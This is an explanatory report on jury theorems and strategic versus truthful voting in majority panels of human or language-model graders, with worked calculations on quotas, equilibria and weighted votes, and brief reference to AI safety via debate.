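# Strategic voting and truthful reporting in majority-vote panels of AI or human graders

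## What is a jury theorem, and what does it assume about voters?

Suppose an AI system has answered a chemistry problem and nine graders check the answer. Each grader examines it alone and votes "correct" or "wrong", and the panel adopts the verdict with more votes. A jury theorem is a mathematical result that relates the chance that such a group's verdict is right to the number of members, given certain premises about the voting rule and the members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), political philosophers use these theorems to argue that democracies tend to decide well, and economists and computer scientists also work on them.

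Panels of graders are common in AI development. Companies pay human annotators to mark or compare their models' outputs, and may give the same item to several annotators and keep the majority's label. In language-model judging, a developer gives a language model the question, the answer and grading instructions, and the model returns a verdict. A panel of such judges may consist of several different models or several runs of one model.

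Debate also requires someone to give a verdict. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue against each other before a human judge. Both agents see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements. The agent that the judge decides said the most useful true things wins, and the other loses. In their example, one agent recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first then argues that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only the line of argument the agents chose, not every consideration about holidays. The scheme depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. In their small experiment, the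 judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when competing agents chose the pixels.

Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work is hard for the supervisor to check. A person who cannot do a backflip can still tell whether a robot has done one, but may miss a subtle flaw in a long proof. When single judges are unreliable, an obvious remedy is to have several judges vote, and the argument for doing so goes back to the eighteenth century.

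### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first jury theorem in 1785. It was largely forgotten after his death. The economist Duncan Black rediscovered Condorcet's work in 1958, and the name "Condorcet Jury Theorem" seems to date only from a 1975 article by Bernard Grofman, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In that literature, jurors or voters usually choose between "guilty" and "innocent". The mathematics is the same for graders choosing between "correct" and "wrong".

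Let the panel have an odd number $n$ of graders, so that no tie can occur, and let each grader be right with probability $p$, independently of the others. This probability is the grader's accuracy. The chance that the majority is right is then

$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the chance that exactly $k$ graders are right, and the sum runs over every $k$ large enough to be a majority. With three graders at 70% accuracy, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. By Condorcet's theorem, if $p$ is above one half, $P_n$ rises as the panel grows and approaches 1.

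| Graders | Accuracy 40% | Accuracy 55% | Accuracy 70% | Accuracy 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 55.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 35.2% | 57.5% | 78.4% | 97.2% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 59.3% | 83.7% | 99.1% |
| 9 | 26.7% | 62.1% | 90.1% | 99.9% |

The numbers rise when graders are more than 50% accurate because two graders added to an odd panel are more likely to correct a wrong verdict than to overturn a right one. They can change the verdict only if the existing panel was split by one vote and both of them vote against the majority. Such a change is $p/(1-p)$ times as likely to correct the verdict as to make it wrong, which is 7 to 3 at 70% accuracy. Below 50% accuracy the ratio is less than one, so each enlargement makes the panel less accurate, as the 40% column shows.

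When $p$ is above one half, the majority of a very large panel is almost certain to be right because, by the law of large numbers, the share of right votes settles near $p$. The majority's accuracy can rise slowly as the panel grows, though. If each grader is right 55% of the time, the majority of even 101 graders is right only about 84% of the time.

### Four assumptions

Condorcet's result requires two possible verdicts, one of which is right by a standard that does not depend on the vote. The fact that determines which verdict is right is called the state. In a criminal trial, the state is whether the defendant did it, and in a grading panel, it is whether the answer is correct. Chemistry problems and proofs have such a standard, but it is unclear what a panel judging the quality of a poem would be right or wrong about. The restriction to two verdicts matters less, because Christian List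 and Robert Goodin showed in 2001 that a large group choosing among several options by plurality also finds the right one, provided that each member is more likely to pick it than any particular wrong one.

Voters' accuracy must exceed one half. In most modern versions it must do so in each state separately (in grading, both when the answer is correct and when it is wrong), because high average accuracy can hide poor accuracy in one state. If 90% of answers are correct, a grader who approves everything is right 90% of the time but never catches an error. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) allows for voters whose evidence leans one way. Applied to grading, its example is a lenient examiner to whom 80% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones look correct. A large panel of such examiners, each voting as the answer looks to them, would accept nearly every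 wrong answer by simple majority. Their votes still carry information, which a higher quota (the share of "correct" votes needed to accept an answer) would recover. With a quota of 70%, a large panel would nearly always be right. Simple majority is the best rule when the graders are equally accurate and independent and the two states are equally likely beforehand (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In other conditions it can be far from the best.

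Votes must also be independent given the state. For example, if we know the answer is wrong, learning that one grader missed the error should not change how likely we think it is that another missed it. Secret voting does not guarantee this, because graders who never meet may still rely on the same misleading evidence or the same textbook, or work in the same noisy room, and any of these common causes makes their errors correlated. Language models trained on much the same text may well share errors too.

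The damage can be large even when average accuracy stays the same. Suppose graders judge four answers in five with 80% accuracy, but the fifth contains a persuasive mistake (or a correct step that looks absurd) and their accuracy drops to 30%. Average accuracy is still 70%. Yet a panel of nine is right only about 80% of the time, compared with 90% if graders were independently 70% accurate on every answer. Adding graders barely helps, because a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong verdict on the deceptive answers. The philosopher Franz Dietrich described the general difficulty in 2008. To make the independence premise believable, one has to hold fixed all the circumstances that graders share, but most graders go wrong in some of those circumstances, so the accuracy premise then fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly treats Condorcet's limit of certainty as untenable,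 but defends the more modest claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable.

The remaining assumption is that each vote follows the grader's private evidence. It is easy to overlook because the formula uses a single probability per grader to represent both what the grader believes and how the grader votes. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) observed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that most existing proofs made this assumption implicitly. They also noted that it looks innocuous when everyone wants the better alternative to win, since a grader with that aim seems to have no reason to misreport.

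### Informative and sincere voting

Examining the assumption requires a model that separates what graders know from how they vote. Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2025) set out the usual one in *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations*. It has a state, which nobody observes, and a prior, which is the probability that everyone assigns to each state before looking at the particular case. For a grading panel, the state is whether the answer is correct, and the prior is the probability that it is correct before anyone has examined it. Each grader then receives a private signal, which is whatever their own examination suggests. In the simplest version, the signal matches the state with a probability equal to the grader's accuracy. All graders know these probabilities but not one another's signals, and they vote simultaneously without conferring.

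"Voting honestly" can mean two things. A grader votes informatively if it always votes as its signal indicates, for example "wrong" when the answer looked wrong. A grader votes sincerely if it votes for the verdict that is best given only its own information, as if deciding alone. The two often agree, but they can differ because a grader's own information includes the prior, and a strong prior can outweigh the signal.

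Suppose an AI system gets 90% of its chemistry problems right, and a grader judges its answers with 70% accuracy. Of 1,000 answers, 900 are correct, and 270 of those will look wrong to the grader. The other 100 are wrong, and 70 of those will look wrong. So 340 answers look wrong to the grader, but 270 of them, or 79%, are correct. An informative grader votes "wrong" on all 340. A sincere grader who knows the system's record votes "correct" on all 340, so checking the answers doesn't change the vote.

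Nine sincere graders in this position accept all 1,000 answers, including the 100 wrong ones, so they are right 90% of the time. Nine informative graders are right 90.1% of the time, but they catch about 90 of the 100 wrong answers and reject about 89 of the 900 correct ones. Which panel is better depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a correct one.

That comparison of losses sets the acceptance threshold, the probability of being correct above which an answer is better accepted than rejected. If accepting a wrong answer carries a loss of $a$ and rejecting a correct one a loss of $r$, the threshold is $a/(a+r)$. Equal losses give a threshold of one half. If accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the threshold is 90%, and a sincere grader with 70% accuracy and an even prior will vote "wrong" even on an answer that looked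 correct, because it is only 70% confident. With equal losses, informative and sincere voting coincide whenever the grader's accuracy exceeds the prior probability of the more likely state. Where they coincide, both can be called truthful voting.

Theorists usually restrict their models to that region. In *Sincere Voting in Large Elections*, Acharya and Meirowitz (2014) define a sincere voter as one who votes for whichever alternative is more probable given that voter's private information. They then adopt what they describe as a standard assumption, which excludes cases where sincere voters would all vote the same way whatever their signals. Those cases are realistic for a panel that grades a strong AI system. A better system raises the prior probability that its answer is correct, so a grader has to be more accurate before a sincere vote conveys anything about the answer itself.

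### Common interest, pivotal votes and equilibrium

Graders have a common interest when they value the panel's possible verdicts in exactly the same way. A shared wish to be right is not enough. If two graders both want the truth but one is more worried about false acceptances, they have different acceptance thresholds and so lack a common interest. Conflicts in politics can be sharper. In an example from Han and colleagues, legislators vote on a policy whose effect on inflation is uncertain, and one wing wants higher inflation while the other wants lower. Tactical voting would be unsurprising there, but a common interest removes the usual motive for it.

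A grader is pivotal when their vote decides the verdict. In a panel of nine under majority rule, this happens only when the other eight split four to four. If those eight all vote informatively with 70% accuracy, they split evenly about 14% of the time. In a panel of 101, the other 100 split evenly about once in 77,000 cases. Strategic voting means choosing the vote that most improves the panel's verdict, given how the others vote. Since a grader's vote changes the verdict only when the grader is pivotal, a strategic grader chooses their vote with that case in mind.

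A Nash equilibrium is a set of voting strategies in which no grader can gain by changing only their own strategy. An equilibrium is stable, but it can still produce bad verdicts. For example, if all nine graders vote "correct" on everything, a lone dissenter changes the count from 9–0 to 8–1 but not the verdict, so this useless arrangement is an equilibrium. Condorcet's formula gives the reliability of a panel whose members all vote informatively, but it doesn't establish whether informative voting is an equilibrium. Austen-Smith and Banks found that in their model sincere voting by everyone is not an equilibrium, even though all the voters want the same thing.

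## Why would a grader who wants the right verdict vote against their own judgement?

In Austen-Smith and Banks's argument, every grader wants the panel to accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, and regards the two errors as equally bad. The argument does not depend on laziness, bias or a hidden agenda. Austen-Smith and Banks suppose that all graders but one vote truthfully, and ask how the remaining grader should vote. Truthful voting by everyone is an equilibrium only if that grader does best by voting truthfully too.

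A grader's vote changes the verdict only when the other graders are evenly split, so the grader should pick the vote that does better in that case. If the others vote truthfully, an even split in their votes means an even split in their signals, which is evidence about the answer. Combined with the grader's own signal, that evidence may favour the opposite verdict to the one their signal alone supports.

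Under majority rule, a voter should reason as if the others were known to be tied (Laslier and Weibull, 2006, *Commitee decisions*). This holds even though graders vote at the same time and nobody sees a split before voting. Suppose instead that two graders examined the answer first and the panel called in a third only if they disagreed. The third grader would know that two colleagues had come to opposite conclusions, and would be foolish to ignore it. When all three vote at once, the third vote still makes a difference only when the other two disagree, so the best vote is the same.

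### A panel of three lenient graders

Suppose each of three lenient graders recognises a correct answer 90% of the time but recognises a wrong one only 60% of the time. Half of all answers are correct, and the graders' errors are independent given whether the answer is correct. Accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a correct one, so each grader wants the panel to accept an answer whenever it is more likely correct than not. Because each grader is right more than half the time on both correct and wrong answers, a large enough panel of such graders would almost never be wrong if they all voted truthfully.

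Suppose three graders judge 2,000 answers, of which 1,000 are correct and 1,000 are wrong. To each grader, 900 of the correct answers and 400 of the wrong ones look correct. A grader deciding alone should accept all 1,300, because 900 of them, or 69%, are correct. The table sorts these 1,300 answers by how the other two graders vote if they vote truthfully.

| Votes of the other two graders | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Share that are correct |
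|---|---|---|---|
| Both "correct" | 729 | 64 | 92% |
| One each way | 162 | 192 | 46% |
| Both "wrong" | 9 | 144 | 6% |
| All 1,300 answers | 900 | 400 | 69% |

The 69% in the bottom row is an average over three situations. Most of the correct answers are in the top row, where the other two graders have already approved them and a third approval changes nothing. The grader's vote decides only the 354 answers in the second row, where the other two split, and most of those are wrong. The other two graders split on 18% of correct answers and 48% of wrong ones, so a split lowers the grader's confidence that the answer is correct from 69% to 46%. That is below one half, so the better vote is "wrong", even though the answer looked correct.

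If an answer looks wrong to the grader, a split between the other two graders strengthens the case against it. Of the 700 answers that look wrong, the other two split on 306, and 288 of those are wrong. The grader's best reply to two truthful colleagues is therefore to vote "wrong" on every answer, even those that look right to them.

When all three graders vote truthfully, the panel accepts 972 of the 1,000 correct answers and rejects 648 of the 1,000 wrong ones, so it is right 81% of the time. If one grader ignores their own fairly good signal and votes "wrong" on everything, the panel no longer accepts the 162 correct answers in the second row of the table, but it now rejects the 192 wrong ones in that row. It then accepts 810 correct answers and rejects 840 wrong ones, so it is right 82.5% of the time.

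A grader can improve the verdict by voting against their own judgement because the truthful panel accepts answers too easily. Two approvals out of three are weak evidence when the graders approve 40% of wrong answers. If one grader always votes "wrong", the panel accepts an answer only when both of the others approve it. A higher quota would correct the same fault directly. A grader who votes "wrong" on an answer that looked correct still thinks it is 69% likely to be correct, so the vote is not a report of their opinion.

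This reasoning does not lead all three graders to reject everything, which would leave the panel right only half the time. The argument for always voting "wrong" assumed that the other two graders were voting truthfully. Once one grader always votes "wrong", the vote of each of the others matters only when the remaining truthful grader has voted "correct", which is evidence in the answer's favour. A grader who saw "correct" is then 84% confident that the answer is correct and should vote "correct". A grader who saw "wrong" is 27% confident that it is correct and should vote "wrong". Those two therefore do best by staying truthful. What happens when all the graders vote strategically, and whether the panel gains by it, is a separate question.

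### The general calculation

The same reasoning works for a majority panel of any odd size. With $2m+1$ graders, each has $2m$ colleagues and is pivotal when those colleagues split $m$ to $m$. Let $q_C$ and $q_W$ be each grader's accuracy on correct and wrong answers (90% and 60% in the example), and let $\pi$ be the prior probability that the answer is correct.

If the answer is correct, each colleague votes "correct" with probability $q_C$ and "wrong" with probability $1-q_C$. The chance of an even split is then

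$$\Pr(\text{split}\mid\text{correct})=\binom{2m}{m}\,q_C^{\,m}(1-q_C)^m.$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways of choosing which $m$ colleagues approve. If the answer is wrong, a colleague votes "wrong" with probability $q_W$, and the chance of a split is

$$\Pr(\text{split}\mid\text{wrong})=\binom{2m}{m}\,q_W^{\,m}(1-q_W)^m.$$

The ratio of these two chances measures how strongly a split favours one state over the other. The binomial coefficient cancels, and the ratio is

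$$\left[\frac{q_C(1-q_C)}{q_W(1-q_W)}\right]^m.$$

The grader's own signal has a likelihood ratio too. A correct answer looks correct with probability $q_C$ and a wrong one looks correct with probability $1-q_W$, so seeing "correct" multiplies the odds by $q_C/(1-q_W)$. By Bayes' rule, a pivotal grader who saw "correct" should hold the following odds that the answer is correct:

$$\text{posterior odds}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{q_C}{1-q_W}\times\left[\frac{q_C(1-q_C)}{q_W(1-q_W)}\right]^m.$$

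The posterior odds are the prior odds, times the likelihood ratio of one's own signal, times the likelihood ratio of the split. For a grader who saw "wrong", the middle factor is $(1-q_C)/q_W$ instead. The factors can be multiplied because the signals are independent given the state. If the graders shared some source of error, the split would have a different likelihood ratio, and one would have to calculate it from the joint distribution of their errors.

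In the three-grader example, the prior odds are 1, the grader's own signal contributes $0.9/0.4=2.25$, and the split contributes $0.09/0.24=0.375$. The product is 0.84, which is a probability of 46%. With equal losses the grader votes "correct" only if the odds exceed 1. (With other losses, the comparison is with the odds at the acceptance threshold.)

Panel size affects the odds only through the exponent $m$. Each additional pair of graders multiplies the odds by 0.375, while the grader's own signal counts once however large the panel is. In a panel of five, a grader's vote is pivotal only when the others split two to two, and a pivotal grader who saw "correct" is only 24% confident that the answer is correct. In a panel of nine, that confidence is 4%. The benefit of departing from truthful voting can therefore be larger in a panel of five than in a panel of three. A panel of five truthful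 graders is right 83.7% of the time, but this rises to 88.4% if one of them votes "wrong" on every answer.

The bracket in the formula also shows which way a strategic grader leans. The product $q(1-q)$ is largest when accuracy is one half and shrinks as accuracy rises, so graders split more often in the state they find harder to recognise. An even split is therefore evidence for that state. Lenient graders find wrong answers harder to recognise, so a pivotal lenient grader has a reason to vote "wrong". The reverse is true of strict graders, who recognise 60% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones. They split mostly over correct answers, and a strict grader in a panel of three should vote "correct" even when the answer looked wrong.

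Laslier and Weibull prove that if the two accuracies differ, however slightly, there is a panel size beyond which truthful voting under simple majority is never an equilibrium. When the accuracies differ, the bracket is either above or below 1, and raising it to a high enough power outweighs any fixed prior and any single signal. Their proof extends Austen-Smith and Banks's theorem, which covered graders who regard both errors as equally bad, to graders who weigh the two errors differently and start from different priors.

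### When a split carries no information

If graders are equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, $q_C=q_W$ and the bracket equals 1. Half of a pivotal grader's colleagues have approved and half have objected. With equal accuracy, an approval is exactly as strong evidence as an objection, so this split is equally likely whether the answer is correct or wrong. A pivotal grader should therefore hold the same belief as a grader deciding alone and cast the same vote.

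Suppose each of the three graders recognises both correct and wrong answers 75% of the time, the average accuracy of the lenient graders. A grader who sees "correct" is 75% confident in that judgement, and remains so when their vote is pivotal, so the strategic vote is the same as the truthful one. The truthful panel is right 84% of the time. If one grader voted "wrong" on everything, the panel would be right only 75% of the time, no better than a single grader.

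The cancellation also requires an odd panel under simple majority. Suppose four graders, each 75% accurate in both states, need three "correct" votes to accept an answer, and the prior probability that it is correct is 60%. Each grader is pivotal when the other three have voted two to one in favour, which is itself evidence that the answer is correct. A grader who saw "wrong" would be 33% confident in the answer if deciding alone. When that grader is pivotal, the extra approval cancels their own objection, confidence returns to 60%, and the better vote is "correct".

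Truthful voting does not always fail, although summaries of this literature often leave that impression. Part of the reason is the abstract of the 1996 paper, in which Austen-Smith and Banks state that sincere voting "does not constitute a Nash equilibrium". They are referring to the model they analyse, but a reader can easily take this as a claim about panels in general. Their conclusion was narrower, that nobody had yet derived from rational voter behaviour the claim that majorities invariably do better than individuals. Han and colleagues report the finding more exactly when they write that sincere and informative voting "do not always form a Nash Equilibrium".

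A lecture from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology shows how easily two different problems can be confused. In *Information Aggregation and The Wisdom of Crowds*, Wolitzky (2022) assumes that jurors are equally accurate in both states, that the two errors are equally bad, and that the prior probability of guilt exceeds a juror's accuracy. He calculates that a pivotal juror who received a signal of innocence should still vote to convict, and concludes that sincere voting is not an equilibrium. By "sincere" he means voting as one's signal indicates, which this report calls informative voting. His calculation gives a lone juror and a pivotal juror the same belief, as he notes. Informative voting fails here because one signal is too weak to overturn the prior, which would be true even if the jury had a single member.

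The chemistry graders from earlier, who check a system that is right 90% of the time, are in this position. A grader who sees "wrong" is still 79% confident that the answer is correct, both alone and when the other eight split four to four. Informative voting fails there because of the system's record, not because the grader's vote is pivotal. The three lenient graders have an even prior, and each would follow their signal if grading alone, so only the split between the other two can explain why they change their vote.

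The case of equal accuracy offers little reassurance. Laslier and Weibull call it a "knife-edge case", and point out that finding evidence against a guilty defendant is arguably not exactly as likely as finding evidence in favour of an innocent one. In grading, too, confirming a sound proof and finding the flaw in an unsound one are different tasks, and it would be a coincidence if a grader were equally good at both.

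For a panel of a given size, however, truthful voting can be every grader's best reply even if the accuracies aren't exactly equal. If graders recognise 80% of correct answers and 75% of wrong ones, and the prior and the losses are even, this holds in panels of up to 15 but not in panels of 17 or more. If the figures are 75% and 74%, it holds in panels of up to 83. It also depends on the losses. In the lenient panel of three, departing from truthful voting means rejecting 162 more correct answers and 192 more wrong ones. If rejecting a correct answer were a quarter worse than accepting a wrong one, the harm would outweigh the benefit, and the graders should vote truthfully.

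The composition of the electorate can also matter. Acharya and Meirowitz reversed Austen-Smith and Banks's finding for large electorates by adding voters who receive no information in favour of either alternative. Truthful voting thus often fails in large panels under simple majority, but the failure depends on particular features of the panel.

### Does it matter that splits are rare?

A natural objection is that graders are almost never pivotal, particularly in large panels, and that it would be strange to let such an unlikely event determine one's vote. The objection confuses how much a vote matters with which vote is better. Let $s$ be the chance that the others split, given what the grader saw, and let $c$ be the probability that the answer is correct, given the grader's signal and the split. With $a$ and $r$ as before for the losses from a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection, the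 expected advantage of voting "correct" over voting "wrong" is

$$s\times\bigl[r\,c-a\,(1-c)\bigr].$$

The chance of a split multiplies the whole expression. If splits became a thousand times rarer, the advantage or disadvantage of voting "correct" would shrink a thousandfold, but the better vote would stay the same. The same is true in Laslier and Weibull's more general model, where the probability of a tie is a common factor outside the comparison of the two votes. A grader who cares only about the verdict therefore has no extra reason to vote truthfully when splits are rare, because a truthful vote, like a strategic one, can improve the verdict only when the grader is pivotal.

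Rarity does affect how much accuracy the panel loses when a grader votes truthfully. The table is for a lenient grader, with accuracies of 90% and 60%, to whom the answer looks correct and whose colleagues all vote truthfully. The last column gives the expected loss in panel accuracy from voting truthfully, in percentage points, on the answers that look correct to this grader.

| Graders on the panel | Chance that the others split | Confidence when they split | Cost of a truthful vote |
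|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 46% | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 14% | 24% | 7.3 points |
| 7 | 9.5% | 11% | 7.5 points |
| 9 | 7.5% | 4% | 6.8 points |
| 21 | 3.6% | 0.01% | 3.6 points |
| 101 | 0.3% | practically 0% | 0.3 points |

As the panel grows, splits become rarer, and each split becomes stronger evidence that the answer is wrong. From three graders to seven, the stronger evidence has the larger effect, so the expected loss from a truthful vote rises. Beyond seven, a pivotal grader is already almost sure that the answer is wrong, so stronger evidence adds little, while splits keep getting rarer and the expected loss falls towards zero. With 101 graders, a grader who cares only about the verdict has an overwhelming reason to vote "wrong", but doing so hardly ever changes the verdict.

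Other motives can therefore affect the vote. Laslier and Weibull assume that each member, besides caring about the verdict, gets a small personal benefit from voting as they believe. If that benefit stays the same as the committee grows, truthful voting becomes an equilibrium once the committee is large enough, however small the benefit is. In the table, a grader who valued an honest vote 1% as much as a right verdict would vote truthfully in the panel of 101 but not in the smaller ones. A grader who valued it 8% as much would vote truthfully in every panel listed.

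In their own numerical example, the benefit needed to keep a member truthful also rises and then falls as the committee grows. Members are 80% accurate in one state and 70% in the other, and the member in question regards one error as 2.05 times as bad as the other. If the less serious error carries a loss of 1, a benefit of about 0.002 is enough to keep this member truthful in a committee of three. The required benefit is around 0.03 for committees of 5 to 17, and it shrinks towards zero for larger ones. In this example, the incentive to vote strategically is therefore strongest in middle-sized committees, which are about the size a developer might use for grading.

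A preference for voting honestly also eliminates useless equilibria, such as the one in which everybody votes "correct" on everything. In that equilibrium, a grader with even a slight preference for honesty would vote "wrong" when the answer looks wrong, because a single dissenting vote wouldn't change the verdict. Laslier and Weibull prove that if the preference for honesty is strong enough, truthful voting is the only equilibrium.

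Graders could also have motives other than honesty for voting truthfully. Laslier and Weibull consider committee members who care about their reputation and know that the truth, together with their individual votes, may later become public. They mention the Bank of England and the Swedish Riksbank, which introduced rules for publishing individual board members' votes. A grader whose employer sometimes compares individual votes with a known right answer would have a similar incentive. When an answer looks correct to a lenient grader, voting "correct" is right 69% of the time and voting "wrong" only 31%. If all three lenient graders care enough about their individual accuracy, they will vote truthfully, and their panel will be right 81% of the time instead of the 82.5% it could have reached if one of them had voted strategically.

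## When is truthful voting an equilibrium?

The three lenient graders would have no reason to vote against their signals if the panel required all three approvals instead of two. In general, truthful voting is an equilibrium when the quota suits the graders' accuracy, the prior and the losses from the two errors. When the graders are equally accurate, this condition reduces to a simple inequality.

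### The quota test

Suppose a panel of $n$ graders accepts an answer if at least $k$ of them vote "correct". The graders share the accuracies $q_C$ and $q_W$, the prior $\pi$ and the acceptance threshold $t$. If everyone else votes informatively, a grader is pivotal when exactly $k-1$ of the others saw "correct". A pivotal grader who also saw "correct" should therefore reason as if the panel received $k$ "correct" signals in total, or $k-1$ if the grader saw "wrong".

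Let $c_j$ be the probability that the answer is correct when exactly $j$ of the $n$ signals are "correct". Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{c_j}{1-c_j}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{q_C}{1-q_W}\right)^{j}\left(\frac{1-q_C}{q_W}\right)^{n-j}.$$

A pivotal grader who saw "correct" does best to vote "correct" if $c_k$ is at least $t$. A pivotal grader who saw "wrong" does best to vote "wrong" if $c_{k-1}$ is at most $t$. Informative voting is therefore an equilibrium exactly when

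$$c_{k-1}\le t\le c_k.$$

The same inequality determines the best quota for informative votes. Raising the quota from $k$ to $k+1$ changes the outcome only for answers with exactly $k$ approvals, which the panel would now reject, so it helps only if $c_k$ is below $t$. Lowering it to $k-1$ changes the outcome only for answers with exactly $k-1$ approvals, which the panel would now accept, so it helps only if $c_{k-1}$ is above $t$. If neither change helps, larger ones can't either, because $c_j$ rises with every additional "correct" signal. Laslier and Weibull credit Austen-Smith and Banks with the first proof that, for graders with identical beliefs and preferences, truthful voting is an equilibrium exactly when the quota is the best one for informative votes. This holds because a pivotal grader who saw "correct" but votes "wrong" turns an acceptance on $k$ approvals into a rejection, just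 as a higher quota would.

For the three lenient graders (accuracies 90% and 60%, even prior), the probabilities are as follows.

| "Correct" signals out of three | Probability that the answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 46% |
| 3 | 92% |

With equal losses the threshold is 50%. Truthful voting is therefore an equilibrium under unanimity, which requires a threshold between 46% and 92%, but not under simple majority, which requires one between 6% and 46%. A truthful panel that requires unanimity accepts 729 of 1,000 correct answers and rejects 936 of 1,000 wrong ones, so it is right 83.25% of the time. The majority panel is right 81% of the time when all graders are truthful and 82.5% when one always votes "wrong".

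The best quota matters more in larger panels of lenient graders. All the figures below assume truthful votes.

| Graders | Accuracy under simple majority | Best quota | Accuracy at the best quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.0% | 3 | 83.3% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 4 | 91.6% |
| 7 | 85.4% | 5 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 86.6% | 7 | 96.1% |

As the panel grows, the best quota approaches about 69% of the votes. Laslier and Weibull prove that this limiting share depends only on the two accuracies, and not on the prior or the losses. Changing one lenient grader's signal from "wrong" to "correct" multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 13.5. Because nine is less than 13.5, making it nine times as bad to accept a wrong answer as to reject a correct one would raise the best quota by at most one vote in a panel of any size, which matters with three graders but is negligible with a thousand.

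When graders have the same accuracy $p$ in both states, an even split carries no information. With equal losses, the test for simple majority in an odd panel of any size therefore reduces to

$$1-p\le\pi\le p.$$

Graders who are 70% accurate will thus vote truthfully under majority rule if between 30% and 70% of answers are correct.

The chemistry graders fall outside that range, because 90% of the answers they check are correct, but a lower quota can make informative voting an equilibrium for them too. For nine such graders with equal losses, the best quota is four, because an answer with three approvals is 41% likely to be correct and one with four is 79% likely. If all nine vote informatively under this quota, they catch 73 of the 100 wrong answers, reject 23 of the 900 correct ones, and are right 95% of the time, compared with 90.1% under simple majority.

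A chemistry grader who saw "wrong" would still accept the answer if deciding alone. Under a quota of four, that grader is pivotal only if exactly five of the eight colleagues have objected. Together with the grader's own signal, that is enough evidence to justify voting "wrong". A well-chosen quota can thus give graders a reason to report signals they would ignore if deciding alone.

### Different priors and different costs

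Laslier and Weibull keep the graders equally accurate but let them differ in their priors and in how bad they consider each of the two errors. Everyone still wants to accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. The test must now hold for each grader's own prior and threshold. Graders don't need to know one another's priors or losses, because each grader's reasoning assumes only that the others vote according to their signals.

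One can restate the condition by asking how many "correct" signals each grader would want to see before accepting an answer, if they could see all $n$. Truthful voting is an equilibrium under a quota of $k$ when every grader would ask for $k$. Since these numbers are whole, moderate disagreement may make no difference. The odds corresponding to $c_k$ are

$$\frac{q_C\,q_W}{(1-q_C)(1-q_W)}$$

times the odds corresponding to $c_{k-1}$. This ratio is 5.4 for graders who are 70% accurate in both states and 81 for graders who are 90% accurate, so more accurate graders can disagree more about costs and still all vote truthfully.

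Disagreement can still narrowly prevent truthful voting from being an equilibrium. In Laslier and Weibull's example, put in grading terms, three graders each recognise 70% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones. One regards rejecting a correct answer as 2.05 times as bad as accepting a wrong one, while the other two regard the errors as equally bad. Simple majority minimises the sum of their expected losses. But an answer with one "correct" signal out of three is 33.0% likely to be correct, and the first grader's threshold for accepting it is 32.8%. One signal is therefore enough for this grader but not for the other two, so truthful voting is not an equilibrium. Laslier and Weibull prove that if truthful voting is an equilibrium, the quota is the best one for the panel as a whole. As this example shows, the converse holds only if all the members would require the same number of signals.

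### Unequal graders and weighted votes

If some graders are more accurate than others, counting approvals discards information about who gave them. Suppose that the graders again have a common interest, and that grader $i$ has accuracies $q_{C,i}$ and $q_{W,i}$. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the posterior odds is the logarithm of the prior odds plus a separate contribution from each signal. When grader $i$'s signal changes from "wrong" to "correct", the total rises by

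$$w_i=\log\frac{q_{C,i}\,q_{W,i}}{(1-q_{C,i})(1-q_{W,i})}.$$

The best possible rule gives each grader the weight $w_i$ and accepts the answer if the weights of the approving graders add up to at least

$$\log\left[\frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\right]+\sum_i\log\frac{q_{W,i}}{1-q_{C,i}}.$$

For graders who are equally accurate in both states, the weights are proportional to $\log[p_i/(1-p_i)]$, the log-odds weights that Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush derived in 1982. With natural logarithms, the log-odds are 0.41 for a grader with 60% accuracy, 0.85 at 70%, 1.39 at 80% and 2.20 at 90%. One grader at 90% should therefore outvote two at 70%, but not three.

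Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, examine how good voting rules relate to truthful voting in such panels. When graders are equally able, a quota is the best one if and only if informative voting is an equilibrium under it. When they are unequal, one of these two implications holds for weighted rules and the other for quotas.

If the panel uses the best weighted rule, informative voting is an equilibrium. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, give a short proof. If a grader could improve the verdict by, say, always voting "wrong", the panel could get the same improvement from informative votes by adopting a rule that counts that grader's every vote as "wrong". That rule would be better than the best rule, which is impossible.

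However, informative voting does not guarantee that the voting rule is the best one. In Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's counterexample, an expert who is always right votes with two colleagues who are each right two-thirds of the time, with an even prior and equal losses. The best rule is to follow the expert. Under simple majority, the truthful panel errs only if both colleagues do, so it is right 89% of the time. If one colleague always votes the same way, this drops to 83%, so nobody gains by departing from truthful voting alone. But if one colleague always votes "correct" and the other always votes "wrong", their votes cancel out and the expert decides every case. The same can happen with a fallible expert. With one grader at 90% and two at 70%, the truthful majority is right 86.8% of the time. This falls to 80% if one of the weaker graders always votes the same way, but rises to 90% if both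 do so in opposite directions.

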